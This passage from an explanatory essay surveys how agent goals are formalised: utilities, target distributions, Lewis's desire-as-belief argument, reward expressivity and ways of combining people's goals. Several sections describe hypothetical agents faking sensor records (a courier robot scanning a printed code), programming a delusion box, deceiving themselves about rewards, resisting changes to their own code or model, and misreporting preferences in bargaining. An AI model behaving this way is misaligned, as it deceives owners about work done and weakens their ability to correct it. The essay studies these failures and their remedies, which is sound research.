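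Suppose an agent thinks a parcel is equally likely to arrive or be lost, with desirabilities of 1 and −1. Half of the arrivals would be before noon, which makes no difference to their value. With $a=1$, $b=0$, $c=0.5$ and $d=1$, the numbers become:

| Proposition | $P$ | $V$ | $P'$ | $V'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Arrives or is lost | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Arrives before noon or is lost | 0.75 | −0.33 | 0.625 | −0.4 |
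| Lost | 0.5 | −1 | 0.25 | −2 |

The original numbers describe an agent with even expectations that minds a loss as much as it welcomes an arrival. The new numbers describe an optimist that minds a loss three times as much as it welcomes an arrival. Both agents rank the propositions in the same order because the optimist's greater fear of loss exactly cancels its optimism. In planning as inference, by contrast, optimism about luck changed the planner's choices because its utilities stayed the same.

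To see why this works in general, we can multiply the two formulas to get $P'V'=P\,(aV+b)$. Both $P$ and $PV$ are additive over propositions that can't both be true. $P'$ and $P'V'$ are linear combinations of $P$ and $PV$, so they are additive too, which makes $V'$ a proper average under $P'$. The condition on $ad-bc$ guarantees that $V'$ rises whenever $V$ does.

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, interpreted this geometrically in *Probability is Real, and Value is Complex* (2018). Each proposition is an arrow from the origin, with its probability as the horizontal distance and its probability times its value as the vertical distance. The steeper an arrow's upward slope, the better the proposition. In the example, the arrows for "arrives" and "lost" end at (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), and the transformation moves their ends to (0.75, 0.5) and (0.25, −0.5). This slants the whole picture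 sideways but keeps the arrows in the same order. On this reading, preferences fix the order of the arrows but leave some freedom in where to draw the axes, so they don't fully determine how much of an agent's behaviour comes from its beliefs and how much from its values.

An observer who sees only preferences can't use new evidence to tell the two descriptions apart. If the agent learns that $E$ is true, the desirability of $X$ becomes the old desirability of "$X$ and $E$". Both descriptions already gave the same ranking of propositions of that form, so they still give the same ranking after the update. The test at the start of this section works only when we can inspect the distributions themselves.

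Known chances make the probabilities unique. Suppose the agent knows that a fair coin will decide whether the parcel arrives. Under the optimistic description, it must think the coin is three times as likely to land on the side that delivers the parcel, and it must change its mind about the coin if someone swaps the sides. If we require the agent to think the coin is fair, $c$ must be zero. The probabilities are also unique if desirabilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit, because any nonzero $c$ would make some probabilities negative.

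This transformation is easy to confuse with the logarithmic one. Adele Lopez connected the two in the comments on johnswentworth's essay, and AlexMennen replied that only the Jeffrey–Bolker construction uses the agent's own probabilities.

In the example, utilities of 1 and −1 at a temperature of 1 give a target of 0.88 for arrival and 0.12 for loss, whatever the agent expects to happen. The Jeffrey–Bolker result does depend on what the agent expects. If the agent had started with a probability of 0.9 for arrival, keeping $c=0.5$ would require $d=0.6$, and the new probabilities would be 0.99 and 0.01. Another difference is that a target replaces the utility function and must be combined with a forecast, whereas $P'$ replaces the forecast itself and must be used with $V'$.

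### Lewis's argument

Preferences may not fully separate belief from value, but it doesn't follow that desires are beliefs. The philosopher David Lewis argued against that view in *Desire as Belief* (1988) and a sequel in 1996. His own position, in a line that Junker and colleagues quote, was that "any values can go with any credences", where credences are degrees of belief. His opponents hold that to desire something is to believe that it is good. The argument shows that four premises conflict:

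1. The strength of an agent's desire for $A$ always equals its probability that $A$ is good.
2. The agent revises its probabilities by Bayes' rule.
3. Learning that $A$ is true doesn't change how desirable $A$ is.
4. The agent can be uncertain both about $A$ and about whether $A$ is good, and can learn facts that connect the two.

The third premise comes from Jeffrey's theory, in which the desirability of $A$ is already an average over the ways $A$ could be true. Together, the first three premises imply that learning $A$ can't change the probability that $A$ is good, so $A$ and the proposition that $A$ is good must be statistically independent. But ordinary evidence can make them dependent.

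Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.5 to its parcel arriving early and, independently, 0.5 to an early arrival being good. This gives four equally likely combinations. A reliable clerk then reports that at least one of the two is true, which leaves three. An early arrival is good in two of them, so by the first premise the robot's desire for it rises to 2/3. Next the robot learns that the parcel did arrive early. An early arrival is good in only one of the two remaining combinations, so the desire falls to 1/2, which the third premise rules out.

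Huw Price replied in 1989 that the first premise uses the wrong probability, and that the strength of a desire for $A$ should equal the probability that $A$ is good given that $A$ is true. For the robot, this probability is 1/2 at the start and stays there after the clerk's report and after the early arrival, so the conflict disappears. Lewis did not think this version was inconsistent, but he regarded it as a different doctrine from the one he had attacked.

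Alan Hájek and Philip Pettit's *Desire Beyond Belief* (2004) questioned an assumption not stated in the list, that "$A$ is good" means the same thing before and after the agent learns something. If it means "good by my present standards", its content can change with the agent's state of mind, and Lewis's calculation then compares the probabilities of two different claims. This avoids the contradiction, but many people who think desires are beliefs about goodness want goodness to be a fixed fact that the agent could discover.

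Richard Bradley and Christian List, in *Desire-as-Belief Revisited* (2009), also argued that the formal result doesn't rule out a systematic link between desires and beliefs about value. The third premise is open to question. If a desire measures how much better $A$ would be than what the agent currently expects, then both the desire and the belief that $A$ would be an improvement drop to zero once the agent knows that it has $A$.

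Of the ways of writing a goal discussed so far, uncertain thresholds come closest to desire as belief, because they make the value of an outcome equal to the probability that it counts as a success. They have the form that Price recommended, because an action's expected utility is the probability of meeting the threshold if the agent takes that action. The threshold must be independent of the outcome, which is the same independence that Lewis derived, and evidence can break it in the same way.

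Suppose the robot is on the main road, where 30% of parcels are late, and assigns a probability of 0.36 to the recipient being willing to accept a late parcel. A neighbour then says that the parcel won't be both late and unacceptable to the recipient, which raises that probability to 0.45. But if the parcel is late, the recipient is now certain to accept it, so the value of lateness is 1. The conditional probability gives this value correctly, and Lewis's argument affects only someone who uses the unconditional probability.

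The argument doesn't affect a separate target distribution, because a target probability isn't the probability that an outcome is good, and the agent doesn't revise it when it learns what has happened. However, a similar argument counts against the literal claim that to desire something is to expect it. Suppose the strength of a desire for $A$ depended only on the agent's probability for $A$. Once the agent learned $A$, that probability would be 1. By the third premise, the desire would have been just as strong beforehand, when the probability was lower. The agent would therefore desire every possible outcome equally, including the arrival of the parcel and its loss. A proponent of active inference can avoid this result by exempting the goal from Bayes' rule, as with the fixed prior for body temperature, but then the goal no longer responds to evidence as a belief should.

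## Observations, hidden states and whole histories

A target that stays fixed while beliefs change can still be about the wrong thing. So far, an outcome has included where the parcel ends up, but the courier robot can't see that directly. It sees the depot's tracker, which records a delivery when someone scans a code on the recipient's door. If the robot prints a copy of the code and scans it at the depot, the tracker shows an on-time delivery even though the parcel never leaves its shelf.

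If the tracker is accurate for parcels that go by the main road, the two options compare as follows:

| Score | Main road | Printed code |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility of the tracker's record | 0.708 | 1 |
| Log score of the tracker's record | −0.93 | −0.36 |
| Expected utility of the parcel's fate | 0.708 | 0 |
| Log score of the parcel's fate | −0.93 | −2.30 |

A robot fakes the delivery if its goal is defined over the delivery record, but not if its goal is defined over the parcel itself. This is true whether the goal is a utility function or a target distribution, because the problem is the goal's domain, the set of things to which it assigns numbers. If two actions lead to the same forecast of observations, they get the same score under any goal that depends only on that forecast, so switching from one representation to the other can't help.

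The matching rule protects the owner only by accident. A matching robot rejects the printed code because, like the tunnel, it is too predictable, so the robot takes the main road. But if the robot can also fake "late" and "lost", it can produce all three records in the target's proportions and reach zero divergence without leaving the depot.

### Agents that control their own inputs

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines input tampering as changing how observations relate to the features that matter for the task, beyond the range the designers intended. For example, a robot tampers with its input if it tapes pictures of diamonds to its camera lens, but not if it turns its head, because its designers intended head movements to change what the camera shows.

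Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied the problem with a "delusion box", a device that the agent can program to replace any observation before it reaches the agent. They compared four goals in agents modelled on AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and maximises its total reward.

A reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of its observations, so it can program the box to show the maximum reward of 1 forever. If the agent would earn an average reward of $\bar r$ without the box, it uses the box once its probability that the box exists exceeds $1/(2-\bar r)$. For an average of 0.708, that threshold is 77%, and the agent can raise its probability by exploring. A goal-seeking agent gets utility from reaching certain observations, and that utility halves with every step it waits.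 If the box can produce those observations in one step and reaching them without it would take five, the agent uses the box once its probability that the box exists exceeds 1/16. A prediction-seeking agent sets the box to show something predictable, which gives it the same observations as a dark room without having to find one.

The exception is a knowledge-seeking agent, which wants observations that rule out as many hypotheses as possible. It learns nothing about the world from observations it has written itself, so Ring and Orseau argue that an ideal version won't use the box consistently. However, an agent that wants only knowledge doesn't have delivering parcels as a goal. The information bonus in expected free energy also discourages using the box, but only while the agent can still learn something from its sensors.

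An agent with faked rewards can still be harmful, because it still needs something from the world. Ring and Orseau also let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the optimal reinforcement-learning agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to keep its code intact, because a change to the code could end its stream of maximum rewards.

### Goals about what lies behind the sensor

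The usual repair is to define the goal over hidden states. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed that an agent should learn a model of its environment and then compute utility from the model's hidden states. If $h$ is the history of actions and observations and $z$ is a possible history of hidden states, the utility of $h$ is

$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h)\,u(h,z)$$

If the courier scans a printed code at the depot, the tracker shows a delivery, but that history has low utility because, under the model, the parcel almost certainly hasn't arrived.

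In one of Hibbard's two examples, a switch keeps its value for four steps and is then reset at random. The agent scores 1 whenever its previous action matches the switch. With a working sensor, it can predict the switch on three steps out of four and has to guess on the other, so it averages 0.875. If it overrode the sensor, it would have to guess every time and would average 0.5, so it leaves the sensor alone.

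This agent needs its sensor in order to score well, but the repair also works when information has no use. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) separate the state of the agent's sensors from the state of everything else, which they call the inner state. If utility depends only on the inner state, an action's expected utility depends only on how the action affects that state, so the agent gains nothing by deceiving itself. It might still do so by accident, but they expect this to be rare because self-deception usually takes deliberate effort.

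The designer still has to choose the right part of the state, because sensors are part of the world too. Everitt and Hutter construct a utility function over complete states that equals the reward after the agent has distorted it, so an agent with this utility function has an incentive to deceive itself. Likewise, a target for the state of the tracker's screen is a target over states, but the courier can reach it with a printed code.

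A goal over whole histories can also separate the two cases if the histories include actions. The tracker shows the same thing in both cases, but only one history contains the robot printing a code. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* shows that if some deterministic policy reliably performs a task, a history-based reward can always avoid input tampering by rewarding the agent only as long as it has followed that policy. In a small grid world where the agent should gather diamonds, this means rewarding it for going one step up, one step right and then stopping. But a designer who already knows the right policy could just program it. With a goal about the parcel, the designer doesn't have to anticipate every way of faking a delivery, because the agent uses its model to do that.

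Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, work out the theory of such goals for AIXI. They replace the sum of rewards with a utility function over the whole interaction history, and prove that an optimal policy exists if the function is continuous, meaning that a long enough beginning of any history almost determines its utility. Without continuity, there may be no best policy. Suppose the agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step $t$ gives utility $1-1/t$. The agent should press it eventually, but waiting one more step is always better.

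Histories can also stop, because some of AIXI's hypotheses make no predictions beyond a certain point. Researchers often interpret this as a chance that the agent dies, so the utility function has to cover unfinished histories. Wyeth and Hutter suggest treating the missing predictions as ignorance about what comes next, and valuing an unfinished history by its worst possible continuation. If rewards are never negative and can be zero, the two interpretations give the same values, because the worst continuation adds no reward. They can disagree when every step gives a positive reward, because even the worst continuation is then better than death.

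### When the model changes

A drawback of defining a goal over hidden states is that the goal depends on the agent's model. The designer has to write the goal before the agent has learned the model, so Hibbard starts with a specification, such as "John Smith is healthy", that the agent must later match to something in the model. If the agent finds no match, it fails or keeps searching. The model can also be wrong. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair.

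Even an improvement to the model can damage the goal. Suppose the robot's beliefs are two numbers, the probability that the parcel has arrived and the probability that it is lost, and its target sets the first to 0.9. Retraining could swap the order of the numbers without making any prediction worse. If the target stayed the same, the robot would try to lose 90% of its parcels. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* uses a similar swap to show how a change in the model can reverse an agent's behaviour without any change in the world.

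An agent that foresees such a change may try to preserve its model, possibly by refusing to learn. It could instead translate its goal each time the model changes. This is easy when two labels have been swapped, but harder when the robot had one state called "delivered" and discovers that parcels can also end up in lockers or with neighbours, because the owner may never have decided whether those count. An agent could also plan as if it will use its present model to choose all its later actions. It then has no reason to interfere with the model, but it doesn't protect its goal from bad changes.

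Tampering can also return if the agent learns its goal from observations. In an example from Everitt and Hutter, a chess agent assigns probability 2/3 to a goal under which losing is worth −1, and 1/3 to a goal under which losing is worth 1. Not losing is worth 0 under both. The agent can lose deliberately and fake a reward of 1. That reward for losing is consistent only with the second goal, so the agent would become certain that it was supposed to lose, and it gives this plan a value of 1. Both goals are about the chessboard, but the evidence for them comes through a sensor the agent controls.

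The proposed solution is to allow only actions after which the reward signal has the same probability distribution as an honest signal would. The agent then can't plan to shift its own evidence. It values losing at 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so it tries not to lose. In a simulation with 20 states, an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent always chose a state with a faked maximum reward, while the restricted agent could usually choose only states with honest signals. The restriction requires the designer to identify at least a few situations in which the signal is certainly honest.

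### Targets over both states and observations

Active inference allows either kind of target, and de Vries and colleagues treat the resulting versions of expected free energy as distinct cost functions. An agent with a target over observations can favor the printed code if its model includes that option. Most of the small worlds researchers use for experiments don't offer the option, so success in them is no evidence that the agent would reject it.

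Some derivations require a joint target over states and observations, and the target for states can conflict with the target for observations. Suppose the tracker is wrong 40% of the time, whether or not a parcel has arrived. If every parcel arrives, the tracker shows a delivery 60% of the time, and if none does, it shows one 40% of the time. Any target for parcels therefore implies a target between 0.4 and 0.6 for the record "delivered". Champion and colleagues consider a target of 0.8 with these error rates. The matching target over states would need "probabilities" of 2 and −1, so no such target exists. A robot that had only the target for records could reach 0.8, but only by changing the tracker.

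Champion and colleagues also warn about how a joint target connects states to observations. A designer can take the probability of each observation in each state from the agent's model, or take the probability of each state given each observation. Taking both destroys the goal. Writing $p$ for the target and $q$ for the forecast, Bayes' rule then gives

$$\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}=\frac{p(o)}{q(o)}$$

for any observation $o$ that is possible in every state. The right side is the same for every state, so $p(s)$ is a multiple of $q(s)$. Since both add up to one, they are equal, and the agent wants exactly the states it already expects. Champion and colleagues find this problem in older presentations of active inference but not in recent ones.

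When a theory needs targets over both hidden states and observations, some consider it safer to start with states, because a target over states always implies a valid target over observations. But states learned by a neural network may have no clear meaning, so a target over observations may be the only one a designer can write. This is unfortunate because the agents whose states are hardest to interpret may also be the most capable of faking their observations.

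### A separate target for each step

Even with the right states, a target can leave out how events at different times go together. Suppose the robot makes two trips a day, each to the north gate or the south gate. Today it carries a left boot on the first trip and the matching right boot on the second. There is a customer at each gate, and the owner doesn't mind which of them gets the pair. A target over whole days could be:

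| Day | Target for a pair of boots | Target for visiting both gates |
|---|---|---|
| North, north | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| South, south | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| North, south | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| South, north | 0.01 | 0.49 |

The last column is for an owner who wants the robot to visit each gate once. The two goals are opposites, but both give each gate a probability of 0.5 on each trip. If the robot stores only these per-step targets, it has no way to distinguish the two goals. Under the log-score rule, all four days score 2 × log 0.5 = −1.39, so the robot has no preference between splitting the boots and keeping them together.

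Adding up log target probabilities step by step is the same as adding up rewards, so step-by-step rewards have the same limitation. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the rewards for the gate visited on each trip. To keep the boots together after a first trip north, the second trip must pay more for north than for south:

$$r_1(N)+r_2(N)>r_1(N)+r_2(S)$$

After a first trip south, it must pay more for south than for north:

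$$r_1(S)+r_2(S)>r_1(S)+r_2(N)$$

The first condition requires $r_2(N)>r_2(S)$ and the second requires the opposite, so no rewards will work.

The robot can solve this by recording in its state where it took the left boot, so that the second reward can depend on it. Whether rewards can express a goal therefore depends on how much of the past the state contains. For the target distribution, the chain rule makes the second step's target conditional on the first. After a trip north, the boot target gives the north gate a probability of 0.98 for the second trip.

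David Abel and colleagues examined this limit in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) for rewards that depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. They considered tasks stated as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of histories. For each kind, they proved that some tasks have no suitable reward in a given environment. One example is a task in which the agent should act differently in two states but may choose which action goes with which state. They also gave efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward or show that none exists.

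Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is that we can think of all goals as maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. Wyeth and Hutter point out that results on when a sum of rewards can represent an agent's preferences typically assume that the current state contains everything relevant about the past. AIXI can't assume this. This matters in the boots example, because a robot that forgets its first trip can't be rewarded for matching it.

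In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Rohan Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of specifying goals. They found none that is both more expressive than the rest and easy to optimise with current methods. For instance, rewards with an added bonus for randomness can express some tasks that reward machines can't, such as behaving unpredictably. A reward machine is a small automaton that keeps track of past events and changes the rewards accordingly, so it can express some tasks that depend on the past and that rewards with a randomness bonus can't.

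### One run or many

A target may also describe how often an agent visits each state, but not when. Lisa Lee and colleagues proposed state-marginal matching in 2019 as a way to explore. In this method, an agent learns a policy whose distribution over visited states is close to a target. This is an example of convex reinforcement learning. If $d(s)$ is the average share of time the agent spends in state $s$, ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the weighted sum $\sum_s d(s)\,r(s)$, while convex reinforcement learning minimises a convex function of $d$, such as its KL divergence from a target.

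No fixed reward for visiting a gate will make the robot divide its trips equally. If one gate has a higher reward, the robot should always go there, and if the rewards are the same, it has no reason to prefer an equal division. But a changing reward can work. In *Reward Is Enough for Convex MDPs* (2021), Tom Zahavy and colleagues recast the problem as a game in which one player sets the rewards and the other chooses a policy to maximise them. With the KL divergence, the reward for a state is $\log(p(s)/d(s))$, up to a constant. If the target $p$ is 0.5 for each gate and the robot has been going north 80% of the time, so that $d$ is 0.8 for north and 0.2 for south, the reward is −0.47 for north and 0.92 for south. Both rewards approach zero as the robot corrects the imbalance.

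The definition of $d$ as an average hides another choice, because the average is over many runs. Here are three ways to divide two daily trips equally between the gates:

| Policy | Divergence of the long-run average | Average divergence of a single day |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin each morning and go to that gate twice | 0 | 0.69 |
| Toss a coin before each trip | 0 | 0.35 |
| Toss a coin for the first trip, then go to the other gate | 0 | 0 |

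All three policies are perfect in the long run. However, the robot serves only one gate every day under the first policy, and on half of the days under the second. Under the third, it serves both gates every day but has to remember its first trip.

In *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Mirco Mutti and colleagues showed that the best policy for infinitely many runs can be far from the best for one run or a few, and that the best policy for a single run may need to depend on the past. For a convex function $f$, the value at the average is never more than the average of the values, so the long-run score can make a policy look better than it is on individual runs. Ordinary rewards don't have this problem, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages.

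The two versions also differ in whether they fit expected utility theory. An owner who wants both gates served every day can give each complete day a utility equal to minus its divergence from an equal division of trips. Maximising the average of these utilities is ordinary expected utility maximisation. An owner who cares only about the long-run average can't do this with days as outcomes. That owner prefers a coin toss between two trips north and two trips south to either one for certain, which violates the independence axiom. The owner could satisfy the axiom by treating a whole year as one outcome, with a utility that depends on the year's overall division of trips. The robot would then have a reason to take earlier days into account, and to go south more often in December if the coin had sent it north more often before then.

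## Combining goals, and goals with more structure than a score

If the robot serves several people, or one person with several goals, someone has to combine those goals. Two natural ways of combining target distributions can lead to opposite choices.

Suppose Alice and Bob share a kitchen robot that can give a cake to Alice, give it to Bob, or split it. Each of them most wants the whole cake, but would rather split it than see the other get it all:

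| Outcome | Alice's target | Bob's target | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to Alice | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| All to Bob | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Split | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.42 |

### Averaging targets and multiplying them

To get the product column, we multiply the two probabilities of each outcome, take the square root, and rescale the results to add up to one. Statisticians use both methods to combine experts' forecasts, and *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (2013) defines them as weighted arithmetic and geometric means. With weights $w_i$ that add up to one,

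$$p_{\text{average}}(x)=\sum_i w_i\,p_i(x),\qquad p_{\text{product}}(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\prod_i p_i(x)^{w_i}$$

The logarithm of the product is $\sum_i w_i\log p_i(x)-\log Z$. Under the log-score rule, log target probabilities are utilities, so multiplying targets amounts to adding utilities.

Averaging the targets instead gives each outcome a log probability of $\log\sum_i w_i e^{u_i(x)}$, which stays fairly close to the highest of the individual utilities. Giving Alice the whole cake has a log probability of −0.22 in her target and −3.91 in Bob's. In the average target it has −0.89, while the weighted sum of the two utilities is −2.07. An outcome therefore does well in the average if at least one person strongly favors it, but does well in the product only if nobody strongly dislikes it.

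A robot that follows the log-score rule splits the cake under the product target, but under the average target it gives the whole cake to one person and doesn't care which. A matching robot with full control reproduces whichever target it has. Under the average target, it gives each person the whole cake 41% of the time, as if it tossed a coin to decide whose target to follow. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* compares this to a random dictatorship. Under the product target, the matching robot splits the cake only 42% of the time. If it can only split the cake or toss a coin for all of it, it tosses the coin under either target, because the coin toss has the smaller divergence (under the product target, 0.54 compared with 0.88 for splitting).

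The product also depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. If the list contained only "one person gets everything" and "split", Alice and Bob would both assign 0.82 and 0.18. The product would then have the same probabilities, and the log-score robot would stop splitting the cake. Averaging the targets gives the same result whether we merge outcomes before or after. Anyone who multiplies targets should therefore do so before merging outcomes that matter differently to any of the people involved.

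The product is the distribution $p$ that minimises the weighted average of KL divergences $\sum_i w_i D_{KL}(p\,\|\,p_i)$, and the average minimises the same sum with $p$ and $p_i$ swapped. For the product, the minimum value is $-\log Z$, which measures how much the goals conflict. It is 0.84 for Alice and Bob. It would be 0.04 if each instead gave probability 0.90 to splitting the cake, 0.09 to getting the whole cake and 0.01 to the other person getting it.

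In that milder case, both people can gain from combining their targets. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* measures an agent's gain as its expected log target probability under the combined distribution, minus what it would get by sampling from its own target. The product is now about (0.03, 0.03, 0.94), and each person gains 0.04, whereas each loses 1.36 in the original case. The paper proves that it is possible for every agent to gain when there are three or more outcomes, but not when there are only two or when the agents average their targets. For some groups, no choice of positive weights lets every agent gain.

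These results assume that an agent acting alone would sample from its own target. In the milder case, a log-score agent acting alone would always split the cake, which scores better than the combined distribution. The gain comes from making the agents' behaviour less random.

### Harsanyi's theorem

John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem gives a reason to add utilities. Suppose that Alice, Bob and the robot acting for them all satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and that the robot prefers one lottery to another whenever it is at least as good for both people and better for one of them. Then the robot must maximise a weighted sum of their utilities, with positive weights. If each person's utility is the log probability of an outcome under their target distribution, this sum is the log of the product of their targets, each raised to the power of its weight.

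The cake example shows how averaging fails. Each person values half the cake at 0.60, on a scale where 0 means the other person gets it all and 1 means they get it all themselves. Both therefore prefer splitting the cake to tossing a coin for it, which is worth 0.50. But under the average target, the coin toss has a log score of −0.89 and splitting has −1.71, so the robot tosses the coin even though both people would rather split.

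Averaging does work for uncertain thresholds. If a coin flip decides whether Alice's or Bob's standard for success applies, the probability of success is the average of their utilities. That average is 0.60 for splitting the cake and 0.50 for giving it all to either person. Anyone combining two distributions therefore needs to know whether they represent targets or thresholds.

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights. When a log-score robot combines targets, the temperature of each person's target determines how much that person counts, so it is easy to change the weights by accident. Suppose Alice lowers her target's temperature by raising each probability to the power of 1.5 and rescaling, which gives about (0.90, 0.004, 0.096). Under the log-score rule, this wouldn't change any of her own choices. But in the product with Bob's target, "all to Alice" now has a probability of 0.42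 and "split" has 0.41, so the robot gives her the whole cake.

### Geometric rationality

A weighted sum of utilities can't always produce a compromise. If half a cake were worth exactly half as much as a whole one to both people, equal weights would make the robot indifferent between all divisions, and any other weights would give one person everything. Scott Garrabrant's "geometric rationality" instead maximises a weighted product of expected utilities:

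$$\prod_i EU_i(q)^{w_i}$$

With equal weights, giving Alice a share $s$ of the cake scores $\sqrt{s(1-s)}$, which is highest when $s$ is one half. If the two people want a hat that can't be divided, tossing a coin for it scores 0.5, and giving it outright to either person scores zero.

Garrabrant's product differs from the one that combines targets. Multiplying targets combines the utilities for each outcome before the robot averages over chance, so a log-score robot still maximises an expected utility. Garrabrant's rule averages first, so it can prefer a coin toss to either certain result, which violates the independence axiom. It also differs from the matching rule, which rewards randomness of any kind. A geometric agent would simply give Bob the hat if he and Alice both wanted him to have it.

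Garrabrant (2022), in *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism*, points out that adding utilities requires a common scale between people, which their preferences don't provide. If Cookie Monster gets an enormous amount of utility from each cookie, maximising the sum means giving him almost everything. A robot that instead maximised the worst-off person's expected utility would spend nearly all its effort making Oscar the Grouch slightly happier, because he hates everything.

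Multiplying expected utilities avoids both problems, because changing one person's scale multiplies every option's score by the same factor, so Alice would gain nothing by sharpening her target. With equal weights this is the Nash bargaining solution, and Garrabrant shows that there is always some scaling under which it maximises both the sum and the minimum. But the rule needs a zero point for each person, such as what they would get without a deal. If Alice would get a fifth of the cake without a deal and Bob would get nothing, the rule maximises $(s-0.2)(1-s)$ and gives Alice 60%.

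*Total utilitarianism is fine* objects that utility functions already include attitudes to risk. Someone who values half a cake exactly half as much as a whole one is just as happy with an even chance of the whole cake, so a robot that insists on giving them half imposes a caution they don't have. The original Alice and Bob value half a cake at 0.60, so adding their utilities leads the robot to split it. The objection is good when only the two people's own prospects matter, but weaker if they also care about fairness itself, or if neither trusts the other to accept the result of a coin toss.

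Garrabrant's main example is a married couple. Alice wants to move to Atlanta and Bob wants to move to Boston, but there is an 80% chance that Bob will get a job in California, which he would like even more. Suppose Atlanta, Boston and California are worth 3, 1 and 1 to Alice, and 1, 4 and 10 to Bob. Without the California option, Boston would score 1 × 4 = 4 and Atlanta 3 × 1 = 3, so the couple would choose Boston (leaving out the square roots, which don't affect the ranking). With the possible job, a plan to fall back on Atlanta scores 1.4 × 8.2, or about 11.5, and a plan to fall back on Boston scores 1 × 8.8 = 8.8. The couple chooses Atlanta as its fallback because Bob already had a good chance of getting what he wants.

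One commenter replied that an ordinary utility function could represent this if the outcomes included whether Bob got the job. "Atlanta after no offer" could then have a higher value than "Boston after no offer". But with these numbers, the couple would fall back on Boston if the job had only a 1% chance, so the outcomes would also have to include how likely the offer had been. Another objection was that Bob could compensate Alice for moving to Boston, which might leave both better off. Garrabrant agreed that the couple should add utilities if they could make such payments freely, but he had chosen a decision too large for that.

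### Conflict between goals in one agent

Richard Ngo, who co-wrote the work on combining targets described above, argued in March 2025 that active inference includes expected utility maximisation as a special case. If we treat log target probabilities as utilities and set aside the value of information, active inference agents maximise expected utility. Ngo thought active inference still lacked an account of how goals within one agent compete, bargain and form alliances.

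Ngo's special-case claim is correct as stated if the target covers observations, because expected free energy without its information bonus is minus the log score. With the bonus included, however, the rule can be one that no ordinary utility function can reproduce. If the agent can see the state of the world directly, there is no ambiguity, so the full rule is the matching rule, which is such a case.

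Kuhn (2025), in *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis*, tested stronger versions of the claim. Proponents had reported that an expected utility agent is indifferent to the cue in a maze like Parr and Friston's, where entering the wrong arm gives a reward of −1 and the agent can't leave an arm once it enters. Kuhn answers that a proper expected utility agent checks the cue, because guessing has an expected reward of 0 and checking first has a reward of 1.

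In another version, the agent can correct a mistake. Guessing then gives a total reward of 2 or 0 with equal probability, and checking gives 1. An agent that cares only about average reward is indifferent, but one whose utility is the square root of reward prefers to check. The supposed advantage of active inference comes from comparing it with a risk-neutral agent.

Kuhn also describes a paraglider who can climb a safer mountain, with a 60% chance of a flight from 1 km, or a taller one, with a 40% chance of a flight from 1.5 km. Failure means falling into a chasm. Both options have an average height of 0.6 km and an entropy of 0.673, so an active inference agent whose log target probability rises in proportion to height is indifferent between them. A risk-averse utility maximiser chooses the safer mountain. The active inference agent would also choose it if a designer built the target from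 the square root of height instead.

The two theories differ more clearly if the paraglider can also fly from a risk-free hill 1.2 km high. With the original target, the safer mountain scores 0.6 + 0.673 = 1.273 and the hill scores 1.2. The active inference agent therefore chooses the mountain, risking the chasm for a chance at a lower flight than the one from the hill. No utility function that increases with height could lead to this choice. Sharpening the target removes the problem in this case.

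Ngo objects that the usual way of combining conflicting goals rewards exaggeration. Active inference normally weights each signal by its precision, the inverse of its variance. If Alice wants a room at 18°C and Bob wants it at 22°C, and both targets are normal distributions with the same variance, their product is centred on 20°C. If Bob cuts his variance to a third, the centre moves to 21°C. A goal that could adjust its own precision would therefore gain influence by overstating it.

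Bargaining rules can also reward lying about preferences. Nash bargaining removes the advantage of changing one's scale, but Alice can still gain by misreporting how much she values half the cake. If she claims it is worth 0.45 instead of 0.60, the rule gives her the whole cake 9% of the time and splits it otherwise, which raises her true expected utility from 0.60 to 0.63.

Ngo proposes that an agent's internal parts use prediction markets to forecast observations, auctions to choose actions and votes to settle values. One possible voting method picks each option with a probability equal to its share of the vote. Alice and Bob would each vote to get the cake themselves, which amounts to tossing a coin for it. Since both prefer splitting the cake to a coin toss, they could agree to vote for a split instead. The votes define a distribution over outcomes, and the agent can score a plan by its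 divergence from that distribution. Ngo admits that this method encourages voters to start with extreme demands so that they have something to concede. The proposal is only a sketch, and the markets, auctions and votes would work equally well if each part had a utility function.

*Factorised Active Inference for Strategic Multi-Agent Interactions* (Ruiz-Serra, Sweeney and Harré, 2024) simulated active inference agents playing games with one another and found that the agents do not necessarily minimise expected free energy for the group as a whole. So a group of active inference agents need not behave like a single larger one, which supports Ngo's view that the theory needs something more to apply at both levels.

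### Goal-models

In February 2026, in *On Goal-Models*, Ngo proposed the larger change of replacing utility functions with goal-models, which are models of how an agent wants the world to be. Ngo calls the idea "inchoate", and says one benefit is that we can talk about the distance between a belief and a goal, which makes no sense with utility functions.

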